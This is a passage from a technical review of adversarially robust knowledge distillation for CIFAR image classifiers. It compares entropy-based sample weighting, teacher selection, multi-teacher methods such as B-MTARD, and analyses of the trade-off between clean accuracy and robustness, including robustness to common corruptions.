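These are correlations between a handful of teachers, but Lee and Chung changed a teacher's certainty directly. As they mixed more of the true label into the outputs of an effective teacher, the variance rose steadily and overfitting rose with it. This is good evidence that overconfident targets cause overfitting. The evidence that untransferable images do the harm is weaker. After 90 passes through all 50,000 images, training continued on either the 4,839 transferable images or the remaining 45,161. The students reached 44.00% and 43.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively, compared with 44.42% when training continued on all the images. A tenth of the data worked as well as the other nine tenths, but leaving out the supposedly harmful images did not help.

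### Weighting images by the teacher's uncertainty

Lee and Chung's remedy, SAAD (Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation), keeps every image and multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version:

wᵢ = H(T(xᵢ + δᵢ)), where H(p) = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

Entropy is zero for a completely certain answer and ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten classes are equally likely. An answer that is 99% certain, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes, gets a weight of 0.08, while one split 60 to 40 between two classes gets 0.67. Entropy is a proxy for transferability, because testing transferability directly would require attacking the teacher as well.

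They support this substitution by proving a lower bound on an image's transferability score, which is the left side of the inequality minus the right. The bound is H(p) + ln m, where p is the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example and m is the smallest class probability in the teacher's output under a direct attack. They concede that the bound can become useless for overconfident teachers, but it never guarantees a positive score for any teacher. With C classes, the entropy is at most ln C and m is at most 1/C, so the sum can't exceed zero. The case for entropy is therefore empirical. Given one transferable and one untransferable image, entropy ranks them correctly 77% of the time.

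With both of the teachers that had defeated the other methods, SAAD brought ResNet-18 to about 50.3% under AutoAttack, roughly four points above TRADES, with deviations of 0.08 and 0.22. The comparison with other distillation methods is less fair than it looks, because SAAD also averages the student's weights over the second half of training, a known way to reduce overfitting, and the others in the main comparison do not. A separate test with the 63.38% teacher gave every method this averaging:

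| Method | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79 | 46.12 |
| RSLAD | 40.57 | 46.60 |
| AdaAD | 43.27 | 46.19 |
| IGDM | 44.76 | 48.18 |
| SAAD | – | 50.35 |

Weight averaging alone lifts ARD by more than five points, and SAAD's lead over the next best method shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.2. The remaining lead is still several times SAAD's deviation, so the weighting probably helps. With the effective 57.71% teacher, SAAD scored 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%, a difference too small to be meaningful, so SAAD is most useful to someone who can't choose the teacher.

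IAD gives an image more weight when the teacher seems reliable on it, whereas SAAD gives it more weight when the teacher is unsure. CGARD also moves the target towards greater certainty. If Lee and Chung are right, this should be risky with an overconfident teacher. Li and colleagues tested CGARD with only one teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 from which even ARD learned well, so its results with a difficult teacher could be quite different.

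### Images that small networks cannot learn robustly

In their 2026 paper, Lee and Chung call the scarcity of transferable images a symptom and look for the cause in the training data. They trained 60 networks of one architecture, ten with each of six adversarial methods, and saved each at its peak. A training image belongs to the robustly unlearnable set if all 60 misclassify it under a ten-step PGD attack. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the set contained:

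| Architecture | Unlearnable images at epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 |

Whether an image is "unlearnable" depends on the network and the attack as well as the image. Larger networks learn most of these images, so the labels can't simply be wrong. For ResNet-18, the unlearnable set shrinks to 642 images at an attack limit (epsilon) of 4/255 and to 38 at 2/255.

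Shuffling the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images had almost no effect on a ResNet-18 in adversarial training. The network still fit the shuffled labels with nearly 100% robust accuracy, and its accuracy on test images peaked and fell just as before. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did serious damage. The network apparently memorizes the unlearnable images one by one and learns nothing from them that helps it classify other images.

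This memorization makes the model less robust on other images. Between peak robustness and the end of adversarial training, ResNet-18 lost robustness on 10.2% of test images and gained it on 3.3%. It still classified over 95% of the images in the first group correctly when they were clean, but smaller perturbations could now cause errors.

### What the theory proves

Lee and Chung's theory describes an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input consists of a few patches, one carrying the signal and the others containing Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In learnable inputs the signal is a feature u, and in unlearnable ones it is a different feature v. The student is a two-layer network whose weights have no component along v, so it can't respond to v. Both teachers are robust and confident on learnable inputs. On unlearnable inputs, the "good" teacher gives each class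 a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher responds to v and is confident and correct.

The central step needs only one derivative. Let p be the teacher's probability for the correct class, z the student's output in favour of that class, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the student's probability. The distillation loss is −p · ln s(z) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − s(z)), and its derivative with respect to z is

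s(z) − p

On an unlearnable input, the student starts with z near 0, so s(z) is about one half. With the good teacher, p is also one half, so the derivative vanishes and the student learns nothing from the input. With the bad teacher, p is nearly 1 and the derivative is −½, so training keeps pushing z up. Since the student can't respond to v, it can only increase z by fitting that input's noise patches.

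An attacker can exploit the noise that the student has fitted. To give a response of 1 to a noise patch of d values, the student's weights need a component of length about 1/(σ√d) along the patch, spread over all d values. Shifting each value by ε in the worst direction then changes the response by roughly ε/σ. The theory assumes that ε is well above σ, so the attack can overpower the signal from u even though the student has learned u correctly.

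Lee and Chung prove four results, each holding with high probability:

- Adversarial training on learnable inputs alone brings the robust test error close to zero.
- With a few unlearnable inputs in the training data, adversarial training ends with a robust test error of at least about one half.
- Distillation from the good teacher keeps the error close to zero despite the unlearnable inputs, for longer than memorizing takes in the bad cases.
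- Distillation from the bad teacher ends like adversarial training, with an error of at least about one half.

The error counts only learnable test inputs, so it reflects damage to inputs that the student could otherwise handle.

Several of the proof's assumptions differ from real training. An imposed constraint, rather than the student's size, prevents it from detecting v. The number of dimensions must exceed roughly the square of the number of training inputs. The proof allows only about ln d unlearnable inputs, or around eight for a CIFAR image with 3,072 values, whereas 5,217 were measured. The training attack may change only the signal patch, while the test attack may change everything. Lee and Chung regard the restricted training attack as an idealization that makes the failure more telling. But a training attack on the noise patches would presumably penalize weights that depend on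 them, so the proof doesn't establish whether full adversarial training would memorize as much.

Experiments suggest that the pattern holds beyond the setting of the proof. A simulation matched the predictions even though its 200 inputs had only 100 dimensions per patch, far fewer than the theorems require. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a learnable training set with unlearnable images. Robust test accuracy fell for adversarial training and for distillation from an ineffective teacher. It stayed stable with an effective teacher, whose student never fully fitted the unlearnable images.

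The theory brings back part of the capacity explanation, because a teacher does harm when it is confident on images that the student is too small to learn robustly. A large teacher can still work well if its confidence on those images is low, as it seems to be for the 267-million-parameter Rebuffi network. Overconfident labels may also explain why Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially trained WideResNet transferred so little robustness when distilled on clean images, but nobody seems to have measured this.

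### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If the theory is right, a teacher's uncertainty on unlearnable images should predict how well its students turn out. Training 60 networks to find those images would be impractical, so Lee and Chung use a shortcut:

1. Train one network by ordinary adversarial training and keep the version from its peak.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under a ten-step PGD attack.
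3. Give the attacked images to each candidate teacher.
4. Choose the teacher whose outputs have the highest average entropy.

Across 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, this entropy correlated with the students' robust accuracy at more than 0.9, while the teachers' own clean and robust accuracy did not help in choosing a teacher. The next table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 students distilled from each of four teachers, with the same epsilon in training and testing.

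| Teacher | Entropy | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1.906 | 80.18 | 72.03 | 55.47 |
| Rebuffi | 1.582 | 81.42 | 71.13 | 53.48 |
| Bartoldson | 0.872 | 79.89 | 66.70 | 44.39 |
| Gowal | 0.198 | 79.46 | 65.47 | 41.85 |

At 4/255 and 8/255, the students rank in the same order as their teachers' entropies. At 2/255, that order no longer holds and the gap between the best and worst student narrows from 13.6 points to 2.0, as the theory would predict when very few images are unlearnable.

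A correlation above 0.9 is strong enough to use for choosing a teacher, since the test takes one adversarial training run and a bad teacher can waste a week of AdaAD training. It is less clear that the correlation depends on the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung's weighting study found that effective teachers are less certain on attacked training images generally, so a teacher's average entropy over all of them might predict its students' robustness nearly as well. High entropy alone isn't sufficient, because a network that gave every class the same probability would score highest and teach nothing. All 19 candidates were more robust than a ResNet-18 adversarially trained without a teacher, so the criterion should only be used to choose among teachers above that level.

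## Why does robustness cost clean accuracy, and can a teacher lower the cost?

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 is about 94.6% accurate on clean images after ordinary training, but only about 84% accurate after most kinds of adversarial training or distillation. Training with heavy Gaussian noise lowers clean accuracy by a similar amount. Whether a teacher can recover those ten points depends on why they are lost. Some researchers attribute the loss to the data itself, others to training methods or to a shortage of training images.

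### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classes are +1 and −1. An input's first feature equals its class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. The other d features are each only weakly predictive. Each is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and its mean is η in class +1 and −η in class −1.

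If d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, and η = 3/√d, or 0.054, a single weak feature has the right sign only 52% of the time. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier does best by using this average and almost ignoring the first feature.

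An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.108, can move the mean of each weak feature to where it would be in the other class. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the first feature, because that takes a change of at least 1. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on that feature alone, which makes it 95% accurate with or without an attack. This lowers its clean accuracy by nearly five points, and no amount of training data would recover the loss.

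For classifiers between these extremes, Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose first feature points to +1 while the weak features point to −1. Clean inputs from class −1 look like this 5% of the time, and attacked inputs from class +1 look like this 95% of the time. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so if it answers +1, it gets 95 attacked inputs right for every 5 clean ones it gets wrong.

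*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under that paper's own definition. The objection has some merit, because after the attack the weak features typically favour the wrong class by about 66 million to 1 (e¹⁸), while the first feature favours the right class by only 19 to 1. The attacked input therefore looks like a member of the other class, whereas a photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after a change of 8/255.

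### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which starts from a simple split:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that it gets right but that lie within epsilon of its decision boundary, where an attack can change the answer. A trade-off arises when moving the boundary away from some inputs pushes it across others. The split between natural and boundary error holds for any classifier and doesn't by itself imply a trade-off.

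Their example is a line divided into stripes of width epsilon that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every point is within epsilon of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always predicts the same class has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, but its natural error is 50%.

The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

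loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of divergence(f(x), f(x + δ))

The weight 1/λ controls how much clean accuracy the network loses in exchange for more stable outputs. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with PGD-20. The error columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
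|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 12.09 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 16.18 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

Between 0.1 and 0.4, the model gains more than four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but between 3 and 5 it gains less than half a point. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, going from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the loss depends heavily on the task.

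### Are the classes too close together?

The classes overlap or touch in both of these artificial tasks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real image classes do too in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the distance between two images by the pixel value that differs most. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. With an epsilon of 0.031, attacks could turn two images into the same image only if they started within 0.062 of each other. Classes in three other image collections were also separated by more than twice epsilon, except for a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

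Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are well separated. Their proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation smaller than r therefore leaves it closest to its own class, and the prediction doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times epsilon. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

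But this classifier requires every possible member of each class, and a new photograph of a cat isn't at distance 0 from any cat in the training set. Sampled inputs with thousands of dimensions are also almost always far apart. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' task with 3,072 weak features, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 3 in some feature, about 30 times the size of the attack. That sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the task has a provable trade-off. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. Their result removes one reason to think the loss of clean accuracy is inherent in CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that the loss is avoidable.

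Training runs by Yang and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy because they generalize poorly to new images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean training images and 93.5% of the attacked ones, so it was large enough to be both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on. On test images, it correctly classified 83.5% of the clean ones and 43.5% of those attacked with ten-step PGD. Adding dropout to TRADES raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. Clean accuracy was still nine points below that of ordinary training, and Yang and colleagues leave open what would close the rest of the gap.

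### Too few training images

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a shortage of data can make robust training reduce clean accuracy, even when the correct rule is simple and robust and every added example has the right label. Suppose a linear model has two features with true weights (1, 0), and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. With no data on these features, the learned weights are (0, 0). Adding one correct example with features (1, 1) and target 1 changes them to (½, ½). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is wrong. If the features have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to (1 + 10)/4, or 2.75. With more examples, the model would learn both weights correctly.

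They recommend robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labeled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabeled images.
3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss on the clean and the attacked version of each image.

The ordinary network is in effect a clean teacher. For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabeled data, this procedure never gives a higher clean error than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabeled images and tested with a 20-step attack.

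| Training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra images help ordinary training too, so the fair comparison is within each pair of columns. With the extra images, the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrinks from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the drop from TRADES shrinks from 11.2 to 6.7. The labels on the clean images seem to matter a good deal, since an earlier method that used the extra images only to keep the network's outputs stable under attack reached 56.5% robust accuracy but just 83.2% clean accuracy.

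It is unclear whether more training images would remove the remaining drop in clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop shrinks as the labeled training set grows, but Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when images are scarce (mainly on MNIST) and lowers it when they are plentiful. Both findings could be right, because the drop may first grow and then shrink as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that this happens for weak attacks.

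### What a small student adds

A network may also be too small to represent a function that is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this explanation to Nakkiran but doubt that it applies to large networks, which can fit even random labels. It is more plausible for students. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST with TRADES and raised the weight of the stability term from 1 to 6. The larger network's clean accuracy stayed at 99.6%, and its robust accuracy rose from 98.10% to 98.73%. The smaller network's accuracy fell from 99.26% to 97.54% on clean images and from 96.60% to 93.68% under attack. Its accuracy on the training images also fell to 97.5%, so it could no longer fit them.

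Extra data would not fix that kind of failure. Lee and Chung found far more unlearnable images for MobileNetV2 than for the WideResNets, which also suggests that model size matters. A small student may therefore lose clean accuracy both because its data is limited and because it is small, and a teacher can probably do more about the limited data.

### Two teachers: MTARD and B-MTARD

If no single network is both very accurate and very robust, a student can learn from two. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, use an ordinary teacher C for clean images and a robust teacher R for attacked ones:

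loss = w_C · KL(S(x), C(x)) + w_R · KL(S(x + δ), R(x + δ))

The perturbation δ comes from a ten-step PGD attack on the student. On CIFAR-10, the clean teacher is a ResNet-56 with 93.18% clean accuracy and no robustness. The robust teacher is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES. It has 84.91% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The two teachers pull the student in different directions, so the weights matter. MTARD, the first version of the method, adjusts them during training:

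1. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training. The result shows how much of that teacher's signal the student has yet to learn.
2. Set target weights in proportion to these two fractions.
3. Move the actual weights 2.5% of the way to the targets at every update.

If the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the attacked loss to 60%, the targets are 0.25 and 0.75, and training gradually shifts toward the attacked images.

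B-MTARD also balances how certain the teachers are. At temperature 1, the clean teacher's outputs have an average entropy of about 0.05 and the robust teacher's about 0.96, where 2.30 would mean complete uncertainty. After every update, B-MTARD raises the temperature of the more certain teacher by 0.001 and lowers that of the other by the same amount, within a range of 1 to 10. Both temperatures start at 1, the minimum, so the procedure mostly softens the clean teacher's outputs, raising their entropy to about 1.05. Zhao and colleagues call the quantity they balance a teacher's "knowledge scale", but it measures only certainty, so a confidently wrong teacher would score as high as a confidently correct one.

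The temperatures matter more than the weights. Balancing the temperatures raised the average of clean and robust accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points, depending on the attack, over a baseline of two teachers with fixed, equal weights. Balancing the weights as well added at most another 0.33 points.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for two students, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. ARD and RSLAD use the same robust teacher as the two-teacher methods.

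| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57 | 0 | 93.35 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 84.20 | 43.49 | 83.87 | 43.43 |
| TRADES | 83.00 | 49.03 | 77.95 | 45.18 |
| ARD | 84.11 | 48.20 | 83.43 | 46.60 |
| RSLAD | 83.99 | 50.98 | 83.20 | 50.23 |
| MTARD | 87.36 | 46.18 | 89.26 | 41.02 |
| B-MTARD | 88.20 | 47.44 | 89.09 | 44.58 |

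Compared with RSLAD, B-MTARD gains 4.2 points of clean accuracy on ResNet-18 and loses 3.5 points of robust accuracy. On MobileNetV2 it gains 5.9 and loses 5.7. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 gains 6.8 points on clean images (58.25% to 65.08%) and loses 2.5 under AutoAttack (26.50% to 23.98%), and MobileNetV2 gains 7.1 and loses 2.3.

### Comparing methods when one accuracy rises and the other falls

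Zhao and colleagues rank methods by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, which puts B-MTARD just ahead of RSLAD on ResNet-18, at 67.82 against 67.49. This average can be misleading because it can rank an undefended model above a defended one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary MobileNetV2 with 62.09% clean accuracy and no robustness averages 31.05, while ARD, with 45.53% clean and 15.40% robust accuracy, averages 30.47.

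The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), avoids that problem because it is zero when either accuracy is zero. But it reverses the ranking of the same ResNet-18 students, putting RSLAD ahead by 63.4 to 61.7.

Averaging clean and robust accuracy makes sense if users know what share q of inputs will be attacked and all errors are equally serious. Overall accuracy is then (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy, so the plain average corresponds to a q of 50%. Among the ordinary, B-MTARD and RSLAD versions of ResNet-18, the ordinary one is best when q is below about 12%, B-MTARD between 12% and 54%, and RSLAD above that. Few users know this share, and an attacker can change it.

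A safer comparison plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy for the same student and attack. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. B-MTARD dominates adversarial training and MTARD on ResNet-18, and RSLAD dominates TRADES. RSLAD fails to dominate ARD only because ARD's clean accuracy is 0.12 points higher, a difference too small to be meaningful. That leaves ordinary training, B-MTARD and RSLAD, and the choice among them depends on how the student will be used.

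Two points on a plot don't show whether B-MTARD improves the trade-off or only strikes a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Most methods have a setting that exchanges one accuracy for the other, so each has a curve of possible results, and the fair comparison is at equal clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' table gives such a curve for TRADES on ResNet-18. At 87.91% clean accuracy, TRADES has 41.50% robust accuracy under PGD-20. B-MTARD has 54.40% at 88.20% clean accuracy, under an attack with the same number and size of steps. Differences in training explain part of this 13-point gap, but probably not all of it. Zhao and colleagues' own TRADES student is about four points more robust than Zhang and colleagues' at similar clean accuracy.

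Raising the weight of the true labels in ARD also gives worse results than B-MTARD. In Goldblum and colleagues' runs, MobileNetV2 trained this way reached 86.58% clean accuracy and 41.16% accuracy under PGD-20, while B-MTARD reached 89.09% and 50.44%. An accurate teacher's soft labels therefore seem to improve clean accuracy with less loss of robustness than the true labels do, and in this sense a teacher can ease the tradeoff between the two.

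How much B-MTARD improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness depends on the attack. Under a one-step attack, the ResNet-18 trained with B-MTARD is a point more robust than the one trained with RSLAD, and it is also more accurate on clean inputs. Under PGD-20 it is 1.3 points less robust, and under AutoAttack 3.5 points less. The PGD curves probably make B-MTARD look better than it is, and a comparison of whole curves under AutoAttack would be more convincing. Against Square Attack with only 100 queries and no access to the weights, B-MTARD keeps 79.82% accuracy and RSLAD 72.47%, but an attack this weak mostly measures clean accuracy.

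### Two teachers with an information bottleneck

In July 2026, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added a clean teacher to an existing method with one robust teacher, IBD. The information bottleneck is the principle that a network's internal representation Z of an input X should keep what helps to predict the label Y and discard the rest:

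maximize I(Z; Y) − β · I(X; Z)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to compute for neural networks, so IBD replaces the first term with the robust teacher's soft labels and the second with a penalty on the gap between the student's and teacher's inner features.

In the new method's simpler form, Double Distillation, the clean teacher labels the clean images:

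loss = (1 − α) · CE(C(x), S(x)) + α · CE(R(x + δ), S(x + δ)) + β · feature gap to R on x + δ

Joint Distillation also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images. It weights the feature gap on clean images by 1 − α and the gap on attacked images by α. Takahashi and colleagues fix α at 0.9, so attacked images get most of the weight throughout training, whereas B-MTARD varies the balance during training. All students in the next table are ResNet-18 variants, and robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack.

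| Method | Teachers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 1 | 83.40 | 51.49 | 58.05 | 28.39 |
| IBD | 1 | 83.62 | 51.78 | 58.28 | 29.04 |
| Double Distillation | 2 | 84.08 | 51.69 | 59.09 | 28.26 |
| Joint Distillation | 2 | 84.02 | 51.89 | 59.45 | 28.79 |
| B-MTARD | 2 | 89.52 | 45.12 | 65.25 | 23.06 |

Joint Distillation beats IBD on both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only by 0.40 and 0.11 points, and each result is a single figure with no measure of variation. Each method also used the regularization and number of attack steps that worked best for it. When both methods use the same settings, the second teacher in Joint Distillation adds about 0.8 points of clean accuracy and changes robust accuracy by +0.1 or −0.4 points, depending on the settings. Lowering α to 0.85 brings IBD to 83.65% clean and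 52.07% robust accuracy, and Joint Distillation no longer beats it on both. The second teacher also makes training take about 1.5 times as long, which is a lot for such a small gain.

Takahashi and colleagues also added B-MTARD's balancing to their own methods. With it, Double Distillation had 85.12% clean and 50.37% robust accuracy, and Joint Distillation had 86.77% and 47.14%. Both results lie between the original versions and B-MTARD on the plot, so the balancing seems mainly to move a method along the trade-off curve.

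They varied the student's size as well, with a teacher of 46 million parameters:

| Student's parameters | IBD, clean | IBD, robust | Joint, clean | Joint, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87 | 44.29 | 79.56 | 43.55 |
| 5 million | 81.91 | 48.82 | 82.07 | 48.11 |
| 11 million | 83.62 | 51.78 | 84.02 | 51.89 |
| 21 million | 83.93 | 53.52 | 85.08 | 53.36 |

Adding the second teacher raises the smallest student's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and lowers its robust accuracy by 0.7 points. For the largest student, clean accuracy rises by 1.2 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.2. This pattern is consistent with a small network lacking the capacity to follow both teachers, though the differences are small enough that chance could play a part. Student size matters far more. Going from 1 million to 5 million parameters with a single teacher adds 3.0 points of clean accuracy and 4.5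 points of robust accuracy, so a somewhat larger student, if there is room for one, is worth trying before a second teacher.

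## Does robustness to one kind of noise carry over to others?

A student model may well encounter kinds of noise in use that were absent from its training. The main experiments on this question use ordinary classifiers trained on hard labels, without a teacher, so they show how a training perturbation affects a network but not what distillation adds.

### From random errors to nearby ones

The linear example in the first section, where a 1% error rate under noise put the nearest error 0.23 away, is one case of a formula that Ford and colleagues give:

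d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here μ is the error rate under noise, d is the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (−2.33 for 1%). For σ = 0.1, it gives:

| Distance to the nearest error | Error rate under noise |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 10% |
| 0.23 | 1% |
| 0.31 | 0.1% |
| 0.46 | about 1 in 600,000 |
| 1.74 | about 10⁻⁶⁷ |

Adversarial training that moves the boundary from 0.23 to 0.46 would therefore remove nearly all errors under this noise. Training on noise has much less effect on nearby errors. Over 200 passes through the data, a student sees 200 noisy copies of each image, so it will probably never see an error rarer than 1 in 200, which corresponds to a boundary further away than 0.26. The loss also penalizes low-confidence correct answers, which pushes the boundary out somewhat more. An attacker limited to 8/255 can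 move an image by up to 1.74, which may be why training on random noise gave Arani and colleagues' students so little protection.

The formula is exact only for linear classifiers. For any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee does not cover the clean image itself, so the evidence for a link there comes from measured distances. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and noise training both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network tolerated. Adversarial training increased the distance more than noise training did, but increased the noise tolerance less.

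Adversarial training can also make a network less robust to Gaussian noise. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

Testing with random noise can still help detect gradient masking, and it takes little compute. Several published ImageNet defences that relied on masked gradients were no more robust to Gaussian noise than an undefended network. If a student withstands PGD but is no more robust to noise, there is therefore reason to suspect masking, though the digit network shows that this result doesn't prove it.

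### Why two studies rank the methods differently

On CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues found training on Gaussian noise slightly better than adversarial training, but *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) found adversarial training clearly better. The WideResNet-28-10 columns below come from Ford and colleagues and the ResNet-18 columns from Kireev and colleagues. The "without noise" columns leave out all the noise corruptions and were calculated from the results for single corruptions.

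| Training | WideResNet, all | WideResNet, without noise | ResNet-18, all | ResNet-18, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 80.7 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 81.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| Adversarial | 80.9 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | – | – | 85.0 | 83.9 |

Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when the noise corruptions are excluded from the average. In both, adding noise to every training image slightly lowers accuracy on the remaining corruptions, while adversarial training raises it. Ford and colleagues had excluded Gaussian noise from their average but kept speckle, shot and impulse noise, which are similar enough to Gaussian noise to determine the ranking.

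Even with noise excluded, adversarial training helped much more in Kireev and colleagues' experiments than in Ford and colleagues' (3.7 points against 1.0), probably because the training attack was weaker. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' published network, which had trained with an epsilon of 8/255 per pixel value. Kireev and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm) and tried eight limits, with the best results at 0.1. When they limited each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7% at an epsilon of 1/255 but 73.8% at 8/255, no better than with ordinary training. An epsilon of 1/255 allows a Euclidean length of at most 0.22, so the best attacks under both norms were about equally weak. Training with stronger attacks lowers accuracy on clean images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

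Architecture doesn't explain the gap. Kireev and colleagues' tuned ℓ2 training reached 85.5% with a WideResNet-28-10. They used the test corruptions to choose their limits, which could inflate the result, but using four other corruptions gave the same limits for CIFAR-10.

The studies also set the noise level differently. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ between 0 and 0.1 for each image, while Kireev and colleagues used a fixed σ of 0.05. In an image with 3,072 values, noise with this fixed σ nearly always has a length close to 2.8, so the network almost never trains on much shorter perturbations. Its loss was lowest at almost exactly the training σ and higher on less noisy images, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. Leaving half of each batch clean largely removed this effect. At a σ of 0.1, it also raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5%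 to 85.0%, compared with adding noise to every image.

Kireev and colleagues set this result aside because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. But training with noise on half the images also matches adversarial training on the corruptions that aren't noise. It does so without computing attacks, and even their one-step attack lengthened training from 0.8 to 1.3 hours. Soft Randomization adds noise to every image, so leaving some images clean would be an easy improvement to try.

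### The exception of fog and low contrast

Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training helps on each corruption type, by which they mean the benchmark's four categories of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. It doesn't help on every corruption, as their ResNet-18 results show:

| Training | Noise | Blur | Pixelation and JPEG | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
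| Gaussian noise on every image | 84.6 | 75.7 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 58.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 89.8 | 83.3 | 88.8 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
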